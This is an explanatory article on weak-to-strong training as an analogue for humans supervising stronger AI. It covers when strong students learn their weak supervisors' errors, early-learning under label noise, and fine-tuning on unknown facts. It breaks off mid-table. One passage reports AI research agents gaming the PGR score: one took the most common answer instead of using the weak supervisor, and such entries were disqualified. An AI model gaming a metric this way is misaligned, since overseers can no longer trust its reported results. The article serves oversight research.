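# When strong students learn their weak supervisors' errors: the order of learning in weak-to-strong training

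## Weak-to-strong training and how to tell when errors are learned

Weak-to-strong training fine-tunes a capable machine-learning model (the strong student) on labels from a less capable one (the weak supervisor). The student often ends up better than its supervisor, even though some of the labels are wrong and training rewards the student for matching them. The student's accuracy on the real task often peaks partway through training, then drops as the student repeats more of the supervisor's mistakes. This pattern, in which the student learns the errors later, is late-error ordering.

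Interest in weak-to-strong training comes from AI safety. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, proposed the experiment as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems whose work they cannot reliably check, a problem nobody can yet study directly. If a small model's flawed labels can get good performance from a large model, perhaps flawed human judgement can do the same for a system more capable than people. And if the large model learns the flaws when training goes on too long, it matters a good deal when that starts.

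### The experiment

The experiment needs a small model, a large model and a task with known answers. Both models are pretrained, meaning they have learned from a large body of general data before training on the task begins.

For their language experiments, Burns and colleagues turned 22 datasets into yes-or-no questions. They split each dataset in half, keeping related questions (such as two about the same passage) on the same side. They fine-tuned the small model on the true labels of the first half, which made it the weak supervisor, and then used its predictions on the second half as the weak labels. In the language tasks these labels were soft, such as "yes, with probability 0.8". In a parallel experiment on chess puzzles they were hard, meaning that each label was the single move the supervisor rated most likely. The researchers then trained the large model on the weak labels alone,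 which made it the strong student. Finally, they trained a second copy of the large model on true labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of how well the large model can do the task when its supervision has no errors.

All three models then answer the same test questions, which none of them has trained on, and the experimenters check their answers against the correct ones. Burns and colleagues also saved the supervisor's answers to the test questions, which are needed to tell whether a student is repeating the supervisor's mistakes or making its own.

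The usual score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it has reached the ceiling. When Burns and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model, it typically recovered about half the gap on the language tasks. On reward modelling, which involves predicting which of two chatbot replies a person preferred, students usually recovered only about a tenth. The research group EleutherAI repeated the language experiment with open models, using a Qwen1.5 model with half a billion parameters to supervise a Llama 3 model with 8 billion. It found a positive PGR on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. Later work such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same three steps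 and score.

PGR has some awkward properties. It is a ratio, so when ceiling and supervisor are only two points apart, a one-point wobble in the student moves it by 0.5. It can also go below zero. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports students that did worse than their supervisors on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption. And a high PGR does not reveal where the improvement came from. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set a team of AI agents to raise PGR on a task where two of the human researchers had managed 0.23 after a week of tuning. The agents reached 0.97. But on a mathematics task one of them noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and simply used that, with no help from the weak supervisor at all. (Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) adds that the team caught and disqualified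 such entries.)

### An observation and an explanation

The central claim, as people tend to state it, is that the student learns the task first and the supervisor's errors later because it already knew the task. This combines a claim about the order of learning with a claim about its cause, and the first could be true even if the second is false.

Burns and colleagues report that students trained on a weak model's labels often generalize first and then learn that model's errors. Anyone with saved checkpoints and a test set with correct labels can check whether this happens on a given task.

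The second is an explanation based on latent knowledge, which is what the pretrained student represents about the task before it sees any weak labels. On this account, the supervisor's labels teach the student little and only indicate which of its existing abilities the trainers want. EleutherAI puts the idea in Bayesian terms. The training data are better evidence for the supervisor's flawed rules than for the truth, since the flawed rules fit the labels better, but the student starts with a higher prior on the truth. If that is right, the student should learn the truth first and the supervisor's errors later, because the prior dominates after a few examples and the evidence outweighs it after many.

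*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports weak-to-strong experiments on hundreds of checkpoints saved during the pretraining of two families of open language models, Pythia and OLMo. Students from early checkpoints failed to beat their supervisors, but later ones succeeded, and the change was abrupt enough for the paper to call it a phase transition. This is decent evidence that pretraining matters a lot to whether a language model surpasses its supervisor, but it doesn't show the order in which the student learns things. In the paper's mathematical model, the student improves over time and then plateaus at a level that depends on the supervisor's bias, with no later decline.

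Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a proof for a small two-layer network. Their student starts with a low-dimensional subspace, learned in pretraining, that contains the relevant feature, but it doesn't yet know the feature's direction within that subspace. Training on the weak model's outputs then finds the direction. They describe this as eliciting latent knowledge, which seems fair, but that knowledge is only partial, and the supervisor supplies information the student lacked.

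Other results weaken the link between early generalization and latent knowledge. *From Linear to Nonlinear*, a 2025 paper on small image-style networks, proves that a student can surpass its supervisor early in training, while its training loss is still large. Awano and Suzuki point out that this student has no pretraining to draw on, so early generalization can occur without latent knowledge in at least one solvable case. Yao and colleagues accept that such cases exist and limit their own claim to language models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) proposes that a student with 60% accuracy can learn from a supervisor with 70% and finish at 75% because each model is right about things the other gets wrong. Pure elicitation could produce the same three numbers if the 60% understated what the student represented, so final accuracies alone cannot show which explanation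 is correct.

### Accuracy and agreement

Testing the observation takes a little arithmetic. Suppose that every question has two possible answers, and define three fractions on the test set:

- $w$ is the supervisor's accuracy;
- $r$ is how often the student agrees with the supervisor where the supervisor is right;
- $e$ is how often the student agrees with the supervisor where the supervisor is wrong.

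The student can be right in two ways. It can agree with a correct supervisor, which happens on a share $w \cdot r$ of all questions. Or it can disagree with a mistaken one, which happens on a share $(1-w)(1-e)$, because with only two answers available, rejecting the wrong one means giving the right one. Agreement with the weak labels has the same first term and the opposite second one:

$$\text{true accuracy} = w\,r + (1-w)(1-e)$$

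$$\text{agreement with weak labels} = w\,r + (1-w)\,e$$

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, the supervisor gets 700 right, so $w$ = 0.7, and the ceiling model gets 900 right. The figures below are invented to illustrate late-error ordering.

| | Agrees where supervisor is right (of 700) | Agrees where supervisor is wrong (of 300) | Correct answers | PGR | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
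| Early student | 650 | 100 | 850 | 0.75 | 75% |
| Late student | 680 | 220 | 760 | 0.30 | 90% |

The early student correctly answers 650 questions where it agrees with the supervisor and 200 where it disagrees. Its total of 850 closes 150 questions of the 200-question gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. With further training, it gains 30 questions that the supervisor got right but loses 120 that it had been correcting, so its score drops to 760. Over the same period, its agreement with the supervisor rises from 75% to 90%, so the student would appear to improve steadily to someone who could measure it only against the weak labels.

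Subtracting one formula from the other gives

$$\text{true accuracy} - \text{agreement} = (1-w)(1-2e),$$

which is positive exactly when the student repeats fewer than half of the supervisor's errors. A student in that position fits the truth better than it fits the labels it trained on. Burns and colleagues saw this in a handful of settings, when they added a loss term that rewards the student's confidence in its own answers.

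A student's accuracy can fall without the student copying more errors. A third student might agree with the supervisor on 560 of the 700 and 100 of the 300. Like the late student, it gets 760 right and has a PGR of 0.30, so PGR does not distinguish the two. But its $e$ is 0.33, the same as the early student's, and its agreement is only 66%. It has become worse at the task in general, perhaps because fine-tuning damaged something, and has copied nothing new.

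The value of $e$ needs some care as well. With two possible answers, any mistake on a question that the supervisor also missed counts as agreement, whether or not the student learned it from the supervisor. Some questions are just hard. If 80 of the ceiling model's 100 wrong answers fell among the supervisor's 300, the ceiling would have an $e$ of 0.27 without ever having seen a weak label. Against that baseline the early student's 0.33 is hardly suspicious, and the late student's 0.73 plainly is. So the useful evidence is a rise in $e$ during training, to a level well above the ceiling's. Chess is different: there are many wrong moves, and a student that plays the supervisor's particular wrong move gives stronger evidence of copying. (The accuracy formula then becomes an upper bound, since a student can reject one bad move and play another.)

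### Imitating errors and memorizing labels

A rise in $e$ on test questions is error imitation. It is easy to confuse with memorization, in which a model fits the wrong label of a particular training example and learns nothing that carries over to new ones. Memorization is the usual worry about training for too long, because a model that sees the same examples repeatedly can eventually reproduce their labels.

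Burns and colleagues point out that a student can overfit to its supervisor's errors in less than one epoch, before it has gone through the training data once. Because every example is still new to the student at that stage, memorizing individual labels is unlikely to explain a fall in its accuracy on separate test questions. The student has more likely learned a rule that predicts the supervisor's answers, even on new questions. Burns and colleagues argue that with infinitely many weakly labelled examples, plain training should end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero.

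To detect memorization, one counts how often the model reproduces the wrong labels in its training data. To detect error imitation, one computes $e$ on held-out questions. A model can score high on the first measure without doing worse on the second. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) describes larger, deeper image networks that did best on test data after fitting all their corrupted training labels, and for which stopping early brought no visible gain. But it also notes theoretical work on shallow networks in which fitting noisy labels eventually harms generalization. Evidence that a model memorizes wrong labels late is therefore only indirect evidence about when a student imitates its supervisor's errors.

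### Random and systematic errors

Errors differ in whether they follow a rule that a student could learn. Suppose someone flips 30% of a dataset's yes-or-no labels at random. No feature of a question predicts whether its label is wrong. Among questions of any given kind, about 70% of the labels are still correct, so the best guess at the label is the true answer, and more data only makes this clearer. A student can memorize the flipped labels it has seen, but it cannot predict flips on new questions. If its true accuracy is 90%, it is right 90% of the time on questions with correct labels and on questions with flipped ones, so $r$ = 0.9, $e$ = 0.1, and it agrees with only 66% of the labels.

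An error is systematic if it can be predicted from the input. For example, a supervisor that answers "yes" whenever a passage and a question share many words will make the same mistake on a recognizable class of questions. The best prediction of its label on those questions is the wrong answer, so a student that fits the labels better will have a higher $e$.

A weak model's errors are never strictly random. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, stress that the weak label is a fixed function of the input, so the supervisor always gets the same inputs wrong and no outside process corrupts its labels. Even so, not every such error is learnable in practice, because the rule behind it may be too complex for the student to find in the data it has. The error then looks like noise to the student.

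An example from Lang and colleagues shows how much the student matters. Their supervisor is a crude rule that labels a film review positive if it contains "incredible" more often than "horrible", negative if it contains "horrible" more often, and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words can reproduce the rule exactly, including its mistakes, by putting all its weight on those two words. Lang and colleagues instead trained a linear classifier on top of a pretrained sentence representation. The rule mislabels 11% of the negative reviews it covers, while this student mislabeled only 4% of them in the worst of five training runs.

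The researchers' explanation is that a review the rule mislabels often has close paraphrases that the rule labels correctly. A student that treats paraphrases alike cannot copy the mistake without also getting those paraphrases wrong. The benefit disappeared for positive reviews, where such connections were sparser. Positive reviews scored 0.50 on the researchers' measure of connection, compared with 0.85 for negative ones. The rule mislabelled 33% of positive reviews, and the student, again in its worst run, mislabelled 35%.

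## Classifiers trained on randomly corrupted labels

Years before the first weak-to-strong experiments, researchers had seen that image classifiers trained on deliberately scrambled labels tend to learn the true labels first and the wrong ones later. These classifiers start from random weights, with no pretraining, so they have no latent knowledge of the task. The order of learning alone is therefore not enough to conclude that a student already knew the task.

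### The two-phase account

By 2017 researchers knew that a deep network can fit a training set with completely random labels, which raised the question of whether networks simply memorize real data too. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained small networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) after randomizing between 20% and 80% of the training labels. Accuracy on correctly labelled validation images peaked before the networks had fitted their training data, then fell as they fitted the random labels.

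The researchers also estimated how complicated each network's decision rule was by counting the images whose predicted class would flip after a tiny change to the pixels. That count rose sharply as the network went from learning the real pattern to fitting the noise. They concluded that networks learn simple patterns first and memorize afterwards. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, slowed the fitting of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real data.

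Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, flipped 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random and trained a 34-layer image network on the data. At first, the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images. Later it predicted their wrong labels instead.

### Why the correct labels win at first

Liu and colleagues proved that the same two phases occur in a linear classifier, which suggests that the phases have little to do with deep networks in particular.

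In the proof, each input is a point in $p$ dimensions. Inputs of one class lie around $+v$ and inputs of the other around $-v$, where $v$ is a fixed direction, and each input has its own random noise. To separate the classes, the classifier has to find $v$. The researchers replace a share $\Delta$ of the labels with coin flips, so about $\Delta/2$ of all labels end up wrong.

The classifier has a weight vector $\theta$. For example $i$ it outputs $q_i$, the probability of the first class, and the label $y_i$ is 1 for that class and 0 for the other. With $n$ examples and step size $\eta$, one step of training is

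$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i}(y_i - q_i)\,x_i$$

Each example pulls $\theta$ along its own input, with a strength equal to the gap between its label and the current prediction. The course of training depends on how those gaps change. The figures in these steps are illustrative. With $\Delta = 0.4$, 80% of the labels are right and 20% are wrong.

1. At the start $\theta$ is random and $q_i$ is close to ½ for every example, so all examples pull about equally hard. A correct label pulls towards $v$, whichever class it belongs to, and a wrong label pulls away from it. The net pull towards $v$ is (0.8 − 0.2) × ½ = 0.3.
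2. As $\theta$ turns towards $v$, the predictions improve. Once the classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.9, a correctly labelled example pulls with a strength of only 0.1, because there is almost nothing left to correct. A mislabelled one pulls with a strength of 0.9.
3. The correct labels now have a combined strength of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and the wrong ones 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The minority dominates.

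Along $v$, the two sides balance at a probability of 0.8, so moving further in that direction can't fit the wrong labels. But each input's random noise distinguishes it from the others, so with enough dimensions, $\theta$ can use that noise to fit each wrong label separately.

The theorem requires the noise to be small and $p/n$ to lie between $1 - \Delta/2$ and 1. With $\Delta = 0.4$ and 10,000 examples, that means at least 8,000 dimensions. Under those conditions, and with high probability as $n$ and $p$ grow, accuracy on the mislabelled training examples rises from about 0.5 to over 0.9999 by the end of the early stage. If training continues indefinitely, the classifier fits every wrong label.

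An accuracy of 0.5 is chance level, so this classifier starts with no information about the task. It learns to predict the true labels first because the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones and all push its weights in the same direction. The proof covers only the linear case. For deep networks, Liu and colleagues argue by analogy, noting that the same difference between prediction and label appears in the gradient.

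### The two phases in numbers

Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, trained a multilayer perceptron with two hidden layers of 512 units on the 60,000 MNIST training images for 200 epochs. In each run they gave a fixed share of the images a wrong label, drawn uniformly from the nine other digits. After every epoch they counted how many of those images the network assigned to their true digit and how many it assigned to their wrong label. They call the second group memorized. The figures are averages over ten runs.

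| Labels corrupted | Corrupted images given their true label at epoch 5 | Best test accuracy (epoch) | Epoch at which 10% are memorized | Epoch at which 50% are memorized | Memorized at epoch 200 | Test accuracy at epoch 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 97.3% (5.6) | 11.0 | 18.2 | 97.9% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 96.5% (4.9) | 12.0 | 20.1 | 98.0% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 94.8% (4.1) | 11.8 | 20.9 | 97.4% | 43.0% |
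| 80% | 82.8% | 86.3% (3.1) | 10.3 | 23.2 | 96.2% | 20.0% |

At epoch 5 the network had memorized at most 3% of the wrong labels. Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, some time before memorization reached 10%.

In the bottom row, four images in five have the wrong label, yet the network still recovers the true digit for most of them because the wrong labels are spread over nine digits. Among images of a 3, about 20% are labeled 3 and only about 9% are labeled as each of the other digits, so 3 is still the most common label, though not a majority.

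When Baygorrea and Gomes corrupted every label in this way, the true digit was the only label an image never received. The network learned not to predict that digit, and final test accuracy dropped to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. When they drew the labels from all ten digits instead, so that nothing in the image predicted the label, test accuracy was 10.1%.

The last column shows how much late training can reduce test accuracy, which by epoch 200 had fallen to roughly the share of training labels that were correct. The most likely explanation is that the network applies memorized labels to similar new images. The researchers also gave the test images fresh random labels from the same procedure. The network's predictions contained essentially no information about these labels beyond what the true digit provides, so this is not error imitation.

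Memorization doesn't always do this damage. *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes language models trained on arithmetic problems, some with wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. By step 4,000 the models gave the correct answer to nearly all of the mislabelled problems, although the training data never contained those answers. Later they memorized the wrong answers, and by the end they reproduced them almost perfectly while still getting nearly every new problem right.

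The perceptron figures come from one small architecture and synthetic noise. Results under uniform noise were much the same on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images.

### Holding a network to its early predictions

If the early predictions are better than the labels, one could train the network to stick to them. Liu and colleagues do this with early-learning regularization, which adds a term to the usual loss:

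$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_i \log\left(1 - p_i \cdot t_i\right)$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which rewards matching the labels, and $p_i$ is the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the classes for example $i$. The target $t_i$ is a moving average of the network's own past predictions for that example:

$$t_i \leftarrow \beta\,t_i + (1-\beta)\,p_i$$

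The product $p_i \cdot t_i$ is close to 1 when the current prediction and the average both put nearly all their probability on the same class. The logarithm is then very negative, so the network lowers its loss by keeping its predictions consistent with the average of its past ones. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much this consistency matters relative to fitting the labels.

Suppose an image in a two-class problem has the wrong label, and the network and its moving average both give the true class a probability of 0.9. The ordinary loss pushes the true class's score down with a strength of 0.9, while the gradient of the added term pushes it up with a strength of 0.4 × $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 3$ that is 1.2, enough to outweigh the wrong label. If the label is correct, the ordinary loss pushes the score up with a strength of just 0.1, and the added term contributes another 1.2. The added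 term therefore counteracts wrong labels and also prevents the fading of correct labels from the gradient that caused the takeover in the linear model.

The average doesn't need to give old predictions much weight. With $\beta = 0.7$, a prediction from ten updates ago carries less than 3% of the weight of the newest one. The effect of the early phase lasts because the target keeps the prediction near the true class, and that prediction then goes into the next target.

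Liu and colleagues report that the method raised test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.9% to 89.2% with 40% random noise, and from 53.8% to 73.9% with 80% noise. The gain was smaller on Clothing1M, where accuracy rose from 69.1% to 72.9%. That dataset contains a million shopping photographs labelled automatically from the surrounding text, and an estimated 38.5% of the labels are wrong. The networks used on Clothing1M were pretrained on other images and the task is different, so the type of noise may not fully explain the smaller gain.

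In a student project at KTH in Stockholm, Galatolo, Nilsson and colleagues (2021) repeated the CIFAR experiments and reported the results in *Using Early-Learning Regularization to Classify Real-World Noisy Data*. With 20% label noise, the network with ordinary training memorized almost all the wrong labels by epoch 50, while the regularized network memorized only a small fraction. But in their runs the method also improved CIFAR-10 accuracy by about five points when all the labels were correct, so some of its benefit there does not come from resisting wrong labels. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it slightly lowered accuracy with clean labels.

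The method also depends on the network fitting the correct labels before the wrong ones. The moving average preserves the network's early predictions, including any label errors they already contain.

### Does pretraining lengthen the interval?

Networks learn the correct labels before the wrong ones even without pretraining, but pretraining might affect how long they take to start learning the wrong ones. In *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021) tested this with BERT, a pretrained language model. They scrambled up to 50% of the labels in CoNLL-03, a dataset of news text, and fine-tuned BERT to mark the names of people, places and organizations.

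BERT learned the task quickly, then spent several epochs on a plateau where neither training nor validation scores changed much, and only then began to memorize. During the plateau, it reproduced the wrong labels less often than random guessing would have. When training stopped there, scrambling 30% of the labels reduced the validation score by only 0.9%. The plateau was shorter when there was more noise. Two related pretrained models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, behaved similarly.

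The researchers then trained the same architecture from random weights. The plateau disappeared, and the model's fit to the wrong labels improved continuously. The model also forgot more, later returning to a wrong prediction at least once on about 10% of the training examples it had learned, compared with 3% for pretrained BERT.

The architecture and data were the same, so this is good evidence that pretraining lengthens the interval before memorization, at least for this model and task. This may be because a pretrained model learns the real pattern in a few passes through the data, whereas a model trained from scratch is still learning the task when it begins to memorize.

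Pretraining doesn't always produce a clear plateau, though. Tänzer and colleagues also fine-tuned an image network on CIFAR-10 after pretraining on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, and found none. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why their results differ. Pretraining on language may be more useful here, or marking names may suit BERT better than CIFAR-10 suits the image network.

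So latent knowledge may well affect when models learn the errors, even though models can learn them late without it. But all of this evidence concerns randomly inserted errors.

### Why random errors are a weak analogy

A supervisor's mistakes are rarely scattered at random like this, and the timing suggests that students learn them differently. The perceptron needed ten or more passes through the data to memorize even a tenth of its wrong labels, while the students of Burns and colleagues could start overfitting to their supervisor's errors before finishing one pass.

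The linear model gives a possible reason. Under random corruption, the wrong labels have no direction in common, so the classifier has to fit them one by one. If instead the wrong 20% all fall on inputs with a misleading surface cue, we can represent the cue with an extra coordinate, equal to +1 or −1 according to the label the cue suggests and 0 where there is no cue. At the first step, the pull towards $v$ is still 0.3, but there is also a pull of 0.2 × ½ = 0.1 towards the cue. The classifier therefore starts learning the error immediately, at a third of the speed at which it learns $v$.

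In this invented case, the truth's influence still grows faster at first. But if the cue is twice as large in the input, its influence on those predictions initially grows at a rate of 0.4 (a pull of 0.2 times an input of 2), compared with 0.3 for the truth. The student then favors the wrong answer from the start on exactly the inputs that the supervisor gets wrong. Random noise leaves the truth with a large initial advantage, but with systematic errors the order of learning depends on how common the cue is and how large it is in the input.

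Baygorrea and Gomes saw something like this when they replaced each corrupted label with the next digit up, so that a corrupted 3 always became a 4. With 40% of the labels corrupted, the network gave the wrong label to 21% of the corrupted images after one epoch, compared with less than 1% under uniform noise at the same rate. Nearly all of the 21% would be expected if the network were calling some 3s "4" regardless of which ones were mislabeled. It had learned a rule about the class before it memorized individual images.

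The problem appears on a larger scale with labels from real annotators. In *NoiseBench*, Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024) used the same news dataset as Tänzer and colleagues, with six sets of naturally flawed labels from sources including experts, crowd workers, automatic matching against databases, and the language model GPT-3.5. For each set, they made a simulated counterpart with random errors that confused the same categories at about the same rates. They then fine-tuned a large pretrained language model on each version for 100 epochs and tracked its scores against both the noisy and the correct training labels.

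With simulated errors, the model at first matched the correct labels better than the noisy ones it was training on, as the two-phase account predicts. With real errors, it matched the noisy labels better than the correct ones throughout training, as did a smaller model and one that started from random weights.

The real mistakes tend to be plausible. A crowd worker might label "Swiss" as a location, while the simulation put that label on "Grand Prix". Merdjanovska and colleagues call the result immediate memorization, but they also suggest that real errors contain patterns a model can extract. If so, some of what they measured is closer to error imitation than to memorization, and scores on the training data alone can't separate the two.

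Stopping early also achieved little. Ground-truth early stopping, which picks the epoch with the best score on correct test labels, raised the average score only from 77.2 to 77.8 on a 100-point scale that penalizes both missed names and false alarms. Training only on the sentences without errors gave 86.0. The comparison is a little unfair to early stopping, because the baseline ran for just ten epochs, which left less time for later training to lower its score. Still, on the labels produced by GPT-3.5, the best possible stopping point raised the score only from 62.6 to 63.6.

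## Fine-tuning on facts a model knows and facts it does not

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) compares facts a model could already recall with facts it couldn't, within a single training run. This isolates the effect of existing knowledge better than comparing a pretrained network with an untrained one, because those networks differ in many other ways. The results are the most direct evidence that existing knowledge affects the order in which a model fits its training data.

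### Sorting the facts

The researchers used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google language model, before any fine-tuning. Their questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset of simple factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?" They put each question to the model with ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples. For every prompt they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 more answers sampled with some randomness, which makes 170 answers per question. They then sorted the facts into four categories:

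- HighlyKnown (24% of the dataset): the most likely answer was correct under every prompt.
- MaybeKnown (23%): it was correct under some prompts.
- WeaklyKnown (17%): it was never correct, but at least one sampled answer was.
- Unknown (36%): all 170 answers were wrong.

The sorting seems to have worked. Even after fine-tuning, the model correctly answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown questions in the test set.

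Every training set had 6,142 examples and the same mix of question types, and only the share of Unknown facts varied. Training ran for 50 epochs, long enough for the model to fit every example. The test questions shared no subjects or answers with the training data, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pretraining.

### Known facts first, damage later

The model fitted Known facts (the top three categories together) much faster than Unknown ones. In every mixture, accuracy on separate test questions peaked after five to ten epochs, when the model had fitted most of the Known examples but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones, and then declined as the model fitted the rest. When half the examples were Unknown, test accuracy fell from 43.0% at its peak to 38.8% after 50 epochs.

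Gekhman and colleagues also removed the Unknown examples and trained on what remained. At the best stopping point this made almost no difference, but after 50 epochs the models trained without Unknown facts did clearly better. So Unknown facts did little harm until the model actually fitted them. A linear regression over all the mixtures and epochs puts a size on the harm:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

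Here $N$ is the size of the training set, and the other two counts cover only the examples the model has fitted so far. If half of the data is Unknown, fitting all the Unknown examples lowers accuracy by about 4.2 points, which is also how much the model lost between its peak and epoch 50.

The researchers then trained on one category at a time.

| Training facts | Test accuracy, best epoch | Test accuracy, epoch 50 | HighlyKnown test questions, best epoch | HighlyKnown test questions, epoch 50 |
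|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

The bottom row shows that the model missed nearly half of the HighlyKnown questions after it had fitted 6,142 unrelated true facts. Before training, it had answered them correctly under all ten prompts. Accuracy also fell on seven kinds of question that were absent from the training data, but by at most 6 points, compared with up to 14 on kinds that were in it.

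One weakness is that the facts were not randomly assigned to the categories. A model tends to know facts that appear often in its pretraining text, and those might be easier to fit for other reasons. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) partly address this in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*. They taught Llama 3.1 8B the identifier codes of 800 medical terms, and counted a code as latent knowledge if at least one of 50 answers sampled before training was correct. The model learned those codes in 2.9 epochs on average, compared with 11.4 for the others. After they controlled for how often the terms and codes appear in the medical literature, latent knowledge still more than doubled the rate of learning.

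### Replications and a dispute about timing

Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same pattern in two sizes of Qwen 2.5 and in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the models on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts. In the smallest model, accuracy on other HighlyKnown facts peaked at 93% within the first two epochs, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts. When they trained without the Unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

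Kaplan and colleagues also tested why learning new facts makes a model forget old ones, and their results point to interference between similar stored items. When they taught the model invented facts about places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", it forgot facts about real places. When the names were random strings of characters, it forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. Gekhman and colleagues had suggested that a model trained on answers it doesn't know learns to guess, but if that were the cause, any unknown fact should do similar harm.

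Their remedy is related to early-learning regularization. They penalized the model for moving away from the output probabilities of a copy saved after one epoch on known facts. This cut the loss of old knowledge from 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. With a weak supervisor, a similar penalty might protect the student's other knowledge but still let it fit the wrong labels.

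Other papers tested different mixtures of known and unknown facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) replaced one type of fact at a time with unknown examples, and found that the drop in accuracy correlated with changes in how strongly the model's attention layers weighted the key names in a question. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) reports that mixing Unknown and HighlyKnown facts helped a model learn new ones but lowered its score on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions.

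The harm can also come early. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), a model fine-tuned on facts about new individuals lost much of its pretraining knowledge in the first few hundred steps, before it had learned much about those individuals. Mixing in some of the old facts reduced the forgetting. That might explain why the half-and-half mixtures behaved differently, but it doesn't explain why PaLM 2-S, trained on Unknown facts alone, still answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown questions at its best epoch. The timing of the harm evidently depends on more than whether the facts are new.

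### From unknown facts to a supervisor's mistakes

A wrong weak label on a question the student can answer is like a fact that contradicts what the student knows. If a model is slow to fit facts it doesn't know, it should be at least as slow to fit labels that conflict with what it does know. Correct weak labels would behave like Known facts, so the student would fit them first and reach its best accuracy before it learned the wrong ones, much as in OpenAI's accuracy curves.

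Gekhman and colleagues excluded facts that contradict what the model already knows, though these are the case that matters for weak supervision. They considered using invented facts, but worried that pairing a real person with a false birthplace would test how models revise knowledge rather than how they add it.

Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In Praise of Stubbornness*, using the older models GPT-2 and GPT-J. They taught each model 2,000 facts, then 1,000 more that were either new or in conflict with existing ones. With full fine-tuning, the conflicting facts took twice as many epochs to learn as the new ones, and learning them erased much unrelated knowledge. *FineTuneBench* (2024) found that models fine-tuned through commercial services generalized worse from updated facts than from new ones. So extending results about unknown facts to contradicted ones looks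 reasonable, at least for isolated facts.

The bigger problem is that a supervisor's errors can follow a pattern. Learning that the town of Benedict is in Hubbard County doesn't help a model place the next town, so it has to store each Unknown fact separately. But if a supervisor makes a systematic error, such as answering "yes" whenever wording overlaps, the student can learn the same rule from a thousand mistakes. Slow learning of arbitrary facts is therefore poor evidence that a student would learn such a rule slowly. PaLM 2-S took more than five epochs to reach the harmful stage, whereas the students of Burns and colleagues could overfit to their supervisors within one.

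Fine-tuning on wrong answers can also make a model answer new questions wrongly without erasing what it knows. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. On new questions, the model then wrote answers about as wrong as those in its training data, but when it chose between options, its probabilities still favoured the true one. The wrong-answer datasets had no correct labels, so the experiment can't show whether a student would learn correct or wrong labels first.

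All the training labels in the study by Gekhman and colleagues were true, so the model had no supervisor's errors to imitate, and its accuracy later fell because it lost access to old facts. In weak-to-strong training, a similar decline could come from forgetting, error imitation or both.

### A test with four cells

A fairly simple experiment could show whether the student's latent knowledge determines the order in which it learns the weak labels. Before training, the experimenter records the student's answer to every training question, then sorts the examples into four groups by whether that answer matches the weak label and whether the weak label is correct. During training, the experimenter tracks the average loss on the weak labels in each group.

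With two possible answers, the cell also determines whether the prior answer was right. The table shows what three explanations predict: that the prior answer determines the order of learning, that correct labels are learned early because they share a pattern, as in the gradient account of early learning, and that the supervisor's errors follow an easy rule of their own.

| Prior answer | Weak label | Do they agree? | If the prior answer sets the order | If correct labels share a pattern | If errors follow an easy rule |
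|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Yes | Low loss from the start | Low loss from the start | Low loss from the start |
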